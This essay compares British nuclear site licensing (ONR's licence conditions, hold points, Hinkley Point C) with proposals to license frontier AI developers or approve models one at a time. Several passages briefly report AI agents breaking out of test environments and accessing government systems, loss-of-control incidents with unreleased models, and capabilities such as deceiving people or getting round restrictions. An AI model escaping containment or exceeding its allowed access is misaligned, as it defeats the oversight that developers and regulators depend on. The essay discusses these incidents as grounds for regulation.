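# Nuclear site licensing as a model for licensing frontier AI developers

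## How a British nuclear site licence works

A company must by law hold a nuclear site licence before it builds or runs a nuclear reactor in Great Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a statutory corporation that Parliament created in 2013, grants the licence, attaches 36 standard conditions to it and inspects the site for as long as the licence lasts. Most conditions specify a result, and the company (the licensee) writes its own procedures for achieving it. ONR can also hold work at chosen points in a project until the licensee convinces it that the next step is safe.

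People who argue that governments should license frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often cite nuclear power as a precedent. They usually mean nuclear regulation in general, and few AI proposals copy the British licence clause by clause. The British licence is still a useful case because the firm writes many of the rules itself while the regulator keeps the power to stop the firm.

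### Who must hold a licence

Britain has licensed nuclear sites since the early 1960s, currently under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), which the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero published under an international safety convention, reproduces the Act's first section. Nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without a licence. Doing so in England, Wales or Scotland carries a sentence of up to two years in prison.

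The same rule covers plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, and stores that hold radioactive matter in bulk. It doesn't cover fusion plants or reactors that form part of a vehicle or vessel. Parliament never put a figure on "bulk", so ONR chose one. Under *Licensing nuclear installations*, ONR's April 2026 guide for applicants, a store needs a licence once its design capacity reaches 100 times the quantities in a schedule to the 2019 emergency-planning regulations. The conditions within the regime can be broad, but a numerical threshold helps a firm know whether the regime applies to it at all.

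Section 3 of the Act, *Grant and variation of nuclear site licences*, restricts licences to bodies corporate and makes them non-transferable. The Act gives no reason for either rule, though ONR's practice suggests some. The applicant must be what ONR calls the "controlling mind" on the site, with independent authority there even if a parent company supplies the money. It must also control the land for as long as the site needs a licence. For a power station, that can be several hundred years including decommissioning, which no individual could promise. Prosecutors can still charge an individual director whose consent, connivance or neglect led to a health and safety offence.

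A licence cannot be transferred, because ONR grants it on its judgement of one particular organisation. A company that wants to take over a site must apply for its own licence. ONR then assesses that company from scratch and expects it to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first. A licensee must also inform ONR within ten days of learning that a stake of 5% or more in the company is changing hands.

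If ONR revokes a licence or the licensee surrenders it, the licensee normally stays responsible for the site until ONR certifies in writing that no danger from radiation remains, or until a new licence covers the site. Throughout that period, the licensee is also strictly liable for nuclear damage, so claimants need not prove fault, and it must hold insurance or other approved cover to pay claims.

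### What ONR checks before it grants one

ONR may grant a licence once it is satisfied that the applicant can manage nuclear safety on the site and comply with the licence conditions. Much of the evidence concerns the organisation, which needs a capable board, enough money and a documented baseline of competent staff. The applicant can hire contractors, but it must remain an "intelligent customer", able to specify and supervise their work and recognise when it is bad. Someone inside the company must be responsible for the design and approve every change to it.

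The applicant also submits a report showing that the site is suitable, given its geology, external hazards and the people living nearby. It needs an approved security plan. ONR consults the environmental regulator and confirms with the energy department that liability cover is in place. Before deciding, ONR may ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the applicant operates under its new procedures as though it already held the licence, and ONR observes how well they work.

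A company can meet the licensing requirements in stages. When it applies, it must have procedures for eight "building block" conditions, including those on training, safety documentation, management systems and organisational capability. It needs others by the date of grant, and those for commissioning and operation can come later. ONR will not license a new power station whose design falls short of British standards, but the full safety case for construction can come after the licence. ONR sees an advantage in granting the licence early, since the conditions then govern the rest of the development work.

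Obtaining a licence can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the reactor, as it was for Sizewell C, a planned twin-reactor station in Suffolk. The company applied on 30 June 2020. According to DESNZ, ONR's initial assessment left two matters outstanding, the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of land at the site. ONR reassessed the application after the company had settled both, and the licence took effect on 7 May 2024. If ONR had refused, the company would have had no statutory right of appeal and could only have sought an internal review of the process or challenged the decision in court.

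### How the 36 conditions are built

Under section 4 of the Act, ONR must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and it may vary or revoke them at any time. In practice it attaches a standard set. Their full wording is in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), and the set has been stable since: the April 2026 guide lists the same 36 titles and still refers applicants to the 2017 handbook for the text. (Not quite every site has identical wording. Certain defence sites have their own version of LC 3, on property transactions.)

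LC 10 requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for training everyone on site whose work may affect safety. The licensee must submit any parts of those arrangements that ONR specifies for approval, and may not alter an approved part unless ONR approves the change.

That is the full condition, with no syllabus, minimum hours or list of qualifications. The company writes those itself, and because it must implement its arrangements as well as make them, an inspector can hold it to its own procedures. ONR does not have to approve any of them, but if a particular procedure matters enough, ONR can require the company to submit it for approval and, once it is approved, to change it only with ONR's agreement.

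About twenty of the conditions apply this formula to different subjects, including emergencies (LC 11), safety cases (LC 14), maintenance (LC 28) and decommissioning (LC 35). A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough in a specific setting. LC 14 covers every phase from design to decommissioning, and LC 15 adds periodic review because an argument that was sound when the plant opened may not stay sound.

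For construction (LC 19), commissioning (LC 21) and changes to existing plant (LC 22), the licensee must, where appropriate, divide the work into stages, and ONR can forbid it to move from one stage to the next without consent. Under LC 36, the licensee must also classify any change to its organisational structure or resources, including redundancies, by its significance for safety and document the case for it. ONR can order the licensee to halt the change.

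Other conditions impose a duty directly. LC 26 forbids any operation that may affect safety unless suitably qualified and experienced people control and supervise it. LC 27 forbids running a plant unless suitable safety mechanisms are connected and working. Each is a single sentence, and neither requires the licensee to write arrangements or submit anything. A licensee that runs a plant with its safety mechanisms disconnected has broken LC 27, even if its paperwork is in order.

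A few conditions are prescriptive. LC 13 requires the licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven members to advise it. Five members must attend each meeting, including one who is independent of the licensee's operation. The licensee must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must inform ONR and give its reasons.

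Much therefore depends on how "adequate" is interpreted. The licensee first decides what is adequate, and ONR's inspectors test that view using published assessment principles and guides. DESNZ stresses that these are neither intended nor sufficient as design standards, so a company cannot show compliance simply by building to them.

### The regulator's powers

The conditions contain six legal instruments, which ONR issues in writing.

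| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Brings a discretionary control into force | ONR names a construction stage that will need its consent (LC 19) |
| Consent | Permits an activity that ONR has placed under control | Restarting a plant after an ordered shutdown (LC 31) |
| Approval | Locks a procedure or document against change without further approval | Part of the training arrangements (LC 10) |
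| Direction | Orders the licensee to act | Shutting down a plant, operation or process (LC 31) |
| Agreement | Allows a particular course of action, often a departure from a set requirement | A longer interval between maintenance checks (LC 28) |
| Notification | Calls for information | Sending in the safety case before operation begins (LC 21) |

ONR's guide for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), calls these "primary powers". They are written into the licence conditions, so they bind every licensee, and disobeying one is a criminal offence. The company is guilty, and so is any person with duties on the site who committed the breach.

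A licensee can give ONR "derived powers" by stating in its arrangements that certain proposals will not go ahead until ONR has agreed to them. These powers have no statutory basis. For some of the hold points under them, ONR needs no formal instrument and can release the work by email or in the minutes of a regular meeting.

ONR says it uses derived powers, which the licensee itself has granted, because primary powers are inflexible and often more than an activity needs. Both sides can adjust a derived power as a project changes, and the company gets practice in policing itself. The criminal law stays in reserve, and if a licensee ignores a derived hold point or the control proves too weak, ONR can use its primary powers or take other enforcement action. Without the primary powers, the derived ones would amount to a voluntary commitment. DESNZ adds that ONR uses derived powers only where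 it has confidence in the licensee's arrangements, and that it regularly samples those arrangements.

ONR also has the ordinary powers of a safety inspectorate. Its inspectors can enter premises at any time, order improvements by a deadline and stop work immediately if it risks serious injury. In England and Wales they can also prosecute.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

As well as meeting the licence conditions, the licensee has a general duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act requires every employer to ensure the safety of its workers, and of other people whom its work may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". That phrase appears in only three of the 36 conditions, but the duty applies across the whole site.

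The licensee must keep adding safety measures until it can show that the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is therefore still required, and the licensee bears the burden of proof. ONR often calls this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

Licensees usually start with good practice in engineering, operation and safety management rather than with that calculation. DESNZ explains that following established standards will often be enough to meet the legal duty. Where standards are limited or do not fully apply, the licensee has to make the whole case itself that it has met the duty. Regulators consider some risks so high that they would rule out the activity except for exceptional reasons, and others so low that they do not press for further measures. The legal duty applies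 at every level of risk, including the lowest.

The duty also continues late into a plant's life. A 2008 safety review of the Heysham 2 and Torness reactors found that the safety case on water leaking into the reactor was robust but needed some updating. In 2023 the operator, EDF, decided to fit an automatic system to stop such leaks and keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, even though the last of Britain's reactors of this type are due to shut by 2030.

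### One reactor, from licence to first criticality

Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where the EDF company NNB GenCo is building two reactors, has passed through most of the early stages. ONR granted its licence in late 2012. Under the present procedure, the company applying submits an application dossier, ONR's staff write a project assessment report with a recommendation, and the Chief Nuclear Inspector decides. Mike Weightman, who held that post in 2012, said in The Independent's *EDF wins site licence to build first new nuclear power station* that "granting a nuclear site licence does not constitute permission to start construction".

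That permission took more than four years. *Commencement of First Nuclear Safety Concrete at Hinkley Point C* records that ONR issued a specification under LC 19(4) in October 2016, which meant NNB GenCo needed ONR's consent before pouring the first concrete with a bearing on nuclear safety. The key document at this stage is a site-specific pre-construction safety report. ONR (2017) announced its consent in March 2017 and warned that the consent did not cover all of the construction. The concrete was for underground galleries, and the slab beneath the first reactor building needed a separate consent.

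A nuclear regulator may hold up work on a galleries floor, which contains nothing radioactive, because early work can rule out later options, according to ONR's permissioning guide. A company that has poured the wrong foundation could later argue that correcting it would now cost far too much for the safety gained, and it might win under the test of reasonable practicability. ONR steps in before the concrete sets to prevent that argument.

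ONR uses different powers for different structures. ONR's *Commencement of Construction of the Pumping Station at Hinkley Point C* shows that it used a derived power for the first unit's pumping station: NNB GenCo needed ONR's agreement under the arrangements the company had made for LC 19(1). For the first unit's reactor pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the core, ONR (2025) used its primary power and required formal consent. In June 2026, ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026) announced permission for the second vessel. This permission took much less time because inspectors had gained confidence in the licensee's arrangements from the first.

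The next step is bringing fuel onto the site. Under LC 4(5), ONR can require its consent before nuclear matter for a new installation first arrives. The company typically submits a pre-commissioning safety report and then, as testing advances, a pre-operational one. First criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction, is another hold point. ONR can control it as a stage of commissioning under LC 21(4), and under LC 21(8) it can require the company to submit the safety case and withhold consent for operation to begin. Hinkley Point C is still preparing for these steps. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2025), a December 2025 inspection report, describes staff still drafting operating instructions and working out the operating rules, the limits within which LC 23 will oblige them to run the plant. Inspectors returned in May 2026 to examine how the company governs commissioning, and ONR's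 *Hinkley Point C* (2026) rates it green on both licence conditions they examined.

At each hold point, ONR expects the licensee's own governance, including its nuclear safety committee where appropriate, to clear a submission before ONR formally considers it. A lead inspector then gathers advice from specialists and may inspect the site to see whether it is ready. An official with delegated authority makes the decision based on the resulting report. ONR typically advises companies to plan for this to take three months. In exceptional cases, such as a decision likely to draw heavy outside scrutiny or one that raises risk now to lower it later, the official must first get written views from colleagues, who may not confer until all have replied. ONR added that rule to avoid groupthink.

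### The American contrast

The United States has traditionally put more of the requirements into federal rules. Under Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, a company first obtains a construction permit, based on a preliminary safety analysis report, and later an operating licence, based on a final one. Since 1989 Part 52 has offered a combined licence that covers both steps. Unlike a British site licence, an American construction permit is itself permission to build. The American rules also set numerical limits. For decades the rule on emergency cooling has required applicants to show by calculation that the metal cladding around the fuel would not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). A British licensee would normally propose such a limit itself and defend it in its safety case. The difference is one of degree, since some American rules are goal-based too, such as the one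 on maintenance, and the British conditions even fix the quorum of a committee. The American rules are also in flux, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations wholesale.

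## The case for licensing the AI developer under standard conditions

Supporters of a developer licence want the law to treat a frontier AI company roughly as Britain treats a reactor operator. The company would need a licence to develop frontier AI and would be legally responsible for safety throughout. A regulator could revoke the licence if the company proved unfit.

### Why the company should hold the duty

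A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale may apply too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 people from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives several reasons. Someone can steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and have crowdworkers test them before launch. Some models may never go on wide release, because the developer would rather sell inventions made with them.

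In 2023 much of this was a forecast, but by September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other groups were complaining to the Senate that AI companies were not fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). Their letter asks for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, reports in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The committee lists ten gaps in the present rules, including the lack of controls on training and internal deployment.

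The conditions of a nuclear site licence apply years before any fuel arrives. Under a similar licence, an AI developer would already have duties before its next training run began.

Supporters also argue that the developer knows its own systems best. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and that in 2023 both the standards for frontier models and the tests for dangerous capabilities were immature. An official writing detailed rules in those conditions would know less than the company, and the rules might soon be out of date. The British formula of "adequate arrangements" avoids part of this problem by leaving the procedures to the company. *Vision into Action*, by the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, also puts the burden on the developer. It recommends licensing for the most advanced general-purpose systems, with the developer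 having to prove that a system is suitable for release.

The developer's better knowledge is also a reason for distrust. Anderljung and colleagues warn that firms may capture a regulator that knows much less than they do. The ARI letter calls for the government to write the standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". A defender of the British approach could reply that ONR doesn't have to trust licensees, because it can call in any procedure for approval and refuse consent for the next stage. Those powers work only if the regulator employs people who can tell good arrangements from bad ones.

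The strongest argument for licensing a company, rather than approving its models one by one, is that much of a model's safety depends on how the company operates. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to develop frontier AI could require a company to guard against theft, keep registers of safety incidents, and assess risks before each new training run. A company with poor security, or one whose staff are afraid to report problems, will probably bring the same weakness to its next model, even if its last one did well in testing.

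The regulator can also withdraw a licence. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of business, but it can't carry on a licensed business without the licence. Anderljung and colleagues point to finance, where European supervisors can revoke a bank's authorisation. An AI regime would need to copy the rule that normally keeps a nuclear company responsible for its site after it loses its licence. An AI developer that lost its licence would still have the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on its servers, and someone would have to keep guarding them.

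### Proposals for a licence since 2023

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed independent audits and a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability, enforce safety standards and have the power to revoke licences. He didn't specify whether an "effort" meant a company, a project or a single model. Anderljung and colleagues cite that hearing alongside a statement by Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said "I think we need a licensing regime". Matheny wanted security guarantees before deployment and limits on freely sharing the most capable models.

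Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea in more detail and treated licensing as the strictest of several options. The less strict options were voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that could fine companies, name them publicly and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. A developer would need a licence before starting the activity, whereas those penalties would follow a breach.

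"Frontier AI Regulation" describes two licences. A developer would need the first to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it, and would keep the licence by showing that it met safety standards. The second would cover development. The paper acknowledges that approval at that stage is less common, but gives American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess their security risks and submit to inspection. A footnote adds that either licence could attach to the activity or to the entity. The British nuclear licence attaches to the entity, though ONR adds permissions for particular activities.

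Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They warn that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could impose an excessive burden. Rules written too early might lock in a poor understanding of the technology. They could also slow safety research and strengthen the leading companies, so the paper suggests subsidies to help smaller firms comply. Supporters of licensing can now argue that the incidents of 2026 are evidence of possible large-scale harm, but they would still have to show that weaker measures aren't enough.

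Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley took up the idea in the same year in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body first among the framework's five pillars. The senators' 2025 bill approached licensing less directly. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test advanced systems, and the results would inform standards and licensing procedures. The department would also have to develop options for government oversight, possibly including nationalisation, in case the tests suggested superintelligence was likely.

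In October 2023, Time published *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* by Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer. Khlaaf argued that if AI companies liken the dangers of their products to those of nuclear technology, they should accept the kind of safety regulation that nuclear plants face.

The fullest British scheme comes from ControlAI, a campaign group, which wrote its brief while Peter Kyle was technology secretary. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the government's AI Security Institute into a statutory regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

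- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of computing work) to train. The applicant must present detailed plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures.
- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can run faster than 10^17 FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
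- An application licence for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the application makes the model significantly more capable.

The two thresholds cover quite different things. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP per second would need just over three years to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run, so the compute licence would cover facilities much too small to train a frontier model in a few months.

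ControlAI's scheme shares some important features with the nuclear licence. Work can't start without permission, the applicant writes its own safety plans, and a board can order a shutdown. ControlAI calls this "licensing frontier AI developers", but each licence attaches to an activity. The brief has no conditions on staffing, safety committees or reorganisation, and no criteria for when a company would lose its licence. It also prohibits some systems outright, such as those that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems. The 36 nuclear conditions contain no such prohibitions. They control how a licensee runs a reactor but don't limit how powerful the reactor may be.

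### Regulating the company without licensing it

Most AI rules that single out frontier models do so by the computing power used in training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that the law instead single out companies, for instance by how much they spend on AI research and development, and regulate how they behave across all their work. Training compute is a poor guide to danger if developers can make a model more capable by other means, such as letting it reason for longer before it answers. A duty on the company also covers what it does with models it never sells.

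In an essay on insurance and liability, Reddy argues that AI governance should target companies rather than "artefacts like training compute thresholds", just as nuclear regulation targets licensed operators rather than individual reactor components. Insurers could then judge a firm's internal governance, monitoring and deployment safeguards as a whole.

The nuclear example supports putting the duty on the company, but it gives no reason to drop technical thresholds. In Britain the licensee carries the duty. A company needs a licence because of what it does on a site, regardless of its size or spending, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation also examines individual components closely, such as the reactor vessels at Hinkley Point C. An AI law could use a compute threshold to decide who needs a licence and then attach the conditions to the whole organisation.

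American bills have begun to mix the two approaches, mostly without licensing developers. A draft statute by Ball includes a test that a company meets if it averages 25 million American users a month over a year. Affiliates under common control are counted together, so a company can't escape the test by splitting into subsidiaries. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, sorts developers into three classes. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report on its models and on incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety framework (how it will assess and limit severe risks) and undergo an annual audit.

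According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a federal under secretary would license independent verification organisations, and each "very large" developer would have to retain one. The verifier would assess the company's governance, risk monitoring and safety framework, which is close to what ONR examines before it grants a site licence. But the bill wouldn't require the developer itself to hold a licence, whereas an applicant that fails ONR's assessment can't begin.

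(The ATOMIC Act, another American bill of 2026, is easy to mistake for a nuclear-style scheme because of its name. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) explains that it would have government laboratories test AI models for nuclear security risks, such as helping someone develop a weapon. It covers companies that have invested $2 billion in AI over five years or used very large amounts of computing power, and it doesn't license them.)

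### The nuclear-inspired proposals of late 2026

Three pieces published in October and November 2026 are relevant to the comparison, but none of them argues for a British-style licence.

The most specific proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy paper from November. It criticises letting AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous, when nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. It proposes that the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

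Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the models are being built. The paper takes this idea from the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories. Under a third part, which covers only defence, companies whose AI serves high-risk military or intelligence missions would have to disclose known risks and could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious ones.

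Under this plan, as in the British regime, expert inspectors see the work before it is finished, and safeguards increase with the hazard. But there is no licence for a company to lose, and the plan mentions no power to halt a training run. It also reverses the British division of labour, since the government would decide which safeguards each level needs and the examiners would check that the company had them.

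In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October opinion article for Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj looks to the nuclear industry for a model of self-regulation. Bhardwaj argues that AI firms are "hostages of one another" because one reckless company can push the rest to follow, and a serious accident at one would damage them all. He calls government regulation essential but asks whether the companies can act sooner on their own. Self-regulation resembles the site licence in that companies write and police their own standards, but it lacks a regulator who can refuse consent when those standards are poor.

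The nuclear industry's history suggests that this omission matters. American operators have a self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Reddy traces partly to the Price-Anderson Act. The Act makes every licensed operator liable for extra insurance payments after a major accident at anyone's plant, so operators had a financial reason to watch each other. They also already held licences that a government agency could enforce. AI companies share a reputation but have no such pooled liability, so the nuclear example is weak evidence that they would police each other equally well.

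Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security in November, contend that frontier development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, this removes one practical objection to a licence, because conditions on how a company works are useless if nobody can check them. The British licence relies on the same kind of checking. A licence also involves permission to operate and the power to withdraw it, which verification alone doesn't provide.

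### Five organisational conditions translated

The table below translates the five British licence conditions that deal most directly with the organisation into duties for AI developers. The duties in the third column are illustrative and don't come from any bill or regulator. Some of the developer practices in the last column are now required by law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

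| Condition | Nuclear duty | Possible AI duty | What developers already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC 7, incidents | Notify, record, investigate and report incidents on the site | Do the same for escapes from test environments, stolen weights and failed safeguards, including with unreleased models | Report certain incidents under state law |
| LC 12, competent staff | Let only suitably qualified and experienced people do work that may affect safety | Name and assess the people who approve training runs, change safeguards or have access to weights | Set their own hiring and access rules, with no common standard of competence |
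| LC 13, safety committee | Take advice from a committee of at least seven, with an independent member at each meeting | Take the same advice before major training runs and deployments, and send the regulator the records | Some have internal bodies; OpenAI set up an independent board committee in 2024 |
| LC 17, management systems | Run the organisation through systems that give due priority to safety | Apply one documented system to research, security and product decisions | Publish safety frameworks; Anthropic gained certification to an international AI management standard in 2025 |
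| LC 36, organisational change | Keep adequate money and staff, and assess changes that may affect safety before making them | Assess the effect of cutting a safety team, its budget or its computing power | Reorganise as they see fit |

Incident reporting is the closest match, but LC 7 goes further than a statutory list of reportable events. The licensee must also have arrangements for any other incident it considers necessary to record and investigate. If an agent got out of a test environment without doing harm, the company would be expected to find out how it got out.

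LC 12, the competence condition, would be harder to apply to AI developers. ONR can require a nuclear licensee to remove someone from a key supervisory post if it judges that person unfit. Nuclear operators have had decades to work out which jobs affect safety and how to assess the people who do them, while an AI regulator would have to start by identifying those jobs. LC 12 also assumes that people do the work, so a developer that lets AI agents run its experiments would need a rule about which person is responsible for them.

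OpenAI has given its board committee the authority to delay a release. A nuclear safety committee can only advise, but LC 13 ensures that the regulator learns when a company overrules its own safety experts. Copying that rule would require little new administration. Finding independent members may be harder, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for, or hold shares in, the companies that build them.

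A large developer will already have plenty of documented procedures, so the hard part of LC 17 would be giving "due priority to safety". To check this, an inspector would have to look at decisions in which safety conflicted with another goal, such as meeting a launch date, and see which the developer put first.

LC 36 would make the most difference. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. Under a condition like LC 36, OpenAI would have had to classify the change by its importance for safety and document the case for it before dissolving the team, and a regulator could have ordered it to wait. The regulator could not have made the two leaders stay, because when key people resign, LC 36 only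 lets it ask whether the company still has enough competent staff to carry on safely.

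## The case for permission model by model

A company could meet all five of those conditions and still build a dangerous model. Competent staff and an independent safety committee make that less likely, but a regulator who has inspected both doesn't know what the company's next model can do. Some proposals therefore require permission for each model or each large training run, much as a drug company needs approval for each medicine and an aircraft maker for each type of aircraft.

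Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls this approval regulation. His paper *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines it as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. The product stays off the market until the company has produced the evidence.

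### From training plan to deployment card

The 2024 report *Certified Safe* turns the idea into a procedure, based mainly on type certification, the process the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs.

Any company planning to train a model with more computing power than some large threshold would need a Training Authorization from the regulator before starting. The authorization would set out the details of the model, a timeline for training and estimates of how the model's capabilities will develop. The regulator would also verify that agreed safety and security measures were in place.

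The regulator can check the estimates. New abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, so *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints during training to find out how predictable and manageable its progress is. If a model is far more capable than its developer forecast, the developer probably doesn't understand it well enough to continue as planned.

While training continues under monitoring, the regulator and the company draw up a document called the Certification Basis and a plan for satisfying it. The regulator lists the requirements the model must meet before anyone can legally deploy it, and the company plans a set of experiments for each one. The experiments take place after training, and the regulator checks the results against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the company receives a deployment card stating the conditions of legal use.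 It also receives instructions for continued safety, which set the safety and security measures it must maintain after release.

Under this approach, the regulator writes more of the rules than it does in the British nuclear regime. It sets the requirements, and the company chooses only how to show that it has met them. One advantage is that both sides know the standard before the decision. In July 2026 the Cato Institute complained that American vetting of new models had in practice become an "FDA for AI", though nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. A Certification Basis would address that complaint if the regulator could write a good one.

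*Certified Safe* gives four reasons to think approval could work for AI:

- Developers build frontier models in a fairly standard sequence, so a regulator can attach its checks to stages that already exist.
- There are few models to review, because they cost so much. The most expensive training run cost about $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million by 2024.
- Companies know more about their models than the government or the public does, and an application forces them to share some of that knowledge.
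- Thieves could take a model at any point in its development, so national security already calls for controls before release.

The report also cites aviation's safety record: when it appeared, two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. This is weaker evidence for type certification than it looks. The figure leaves out the 346 people killed in 2018 and 2019 when two Boeing 737 MAXs, a model the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA also separately certifies manufacturers' production systems, airlines and pilots, so the low number of deaths can't be attributed to design approval alone.

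*Certified Safe* acknowledges several difficulties. A company might deploy a model without permission, most easily inside its own offices. A threshold based on computing power might cover models that are safe, and the process might slow American innovation. The regulator would also need a list of specific, testable requirements complete enough to guarantee that a model was ready, and reliable experiments to check each one.

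The list and the experiments are probably the hardest part. American rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and engineers can test this by loading a wing until it breaks. There is no agreed standard for how reliably a model must refuse to help someone make a weapon, and a tester can't try every way of asking. The report's most urgent recommendations are therefore to prepare by improving evaluations, starting work early on the conditions for deployment, and developing better ways to track and detect the use of computing power. It also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers by the time approval begins, which would help guard against secret deployment.

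### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Carpenter is cautious about copying the FDA because he knows it well. In *An FDA for AI?*, he and Carson Ezell conclude that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it in a simple form. Carpenter (2024) names several areas of weak fit, including the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about the harms, and risks that may be transmissible.

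A model is less fixed than a pill, which has a set composition and a label stating its use. The model may behave quite differently once a customer gives it new instructions, connects it to other software or trains it further, and the developer may alter it a month later, so it isn't obvious which version the regulator has approved. This objection applies mainly to model-by-model permission. It supports the company-based approach of Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a company is much easier to identify than a product that keeps changing.

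The uncertainty is what economists call Knightian, meaning that nobody can put a sensible probability on the outcome. Drug trials work because researchers can count side effects in a few thousand patients and estimate how common they will be in millions, but AI testers can't estimate the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened this way. A developer licence has the same problem, because an inspector judging whether a company's precautions are adequate also needs some idea of the danger.

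A bad medicine mostly harms the people who take it, but a model that helps one user release a pathogen harms people who never used the model. An AI regulator would therefore often have to weigh one group's benefit against another group's danger, whereas a drug regulator can weigh likely benefit and risk for the same patient. A successful trial among willing users wouldn't settle whether the benefit to them justifies the danger to others.

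### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban some AI systems and pause work on others, then allow that work to resume only with federal permission.

The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as a system that either outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, covering systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

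The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers by getting round restrictions, deceive people, modify the system's own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, and the ban would cover use inside a company as well as public release.

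That list may leave few models eligible for a permit. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The article also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. It is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But if the sponsors are right about current models, the bill would prohibit them, and a developer would have to remove the listed abilities before submitting a model for approval.

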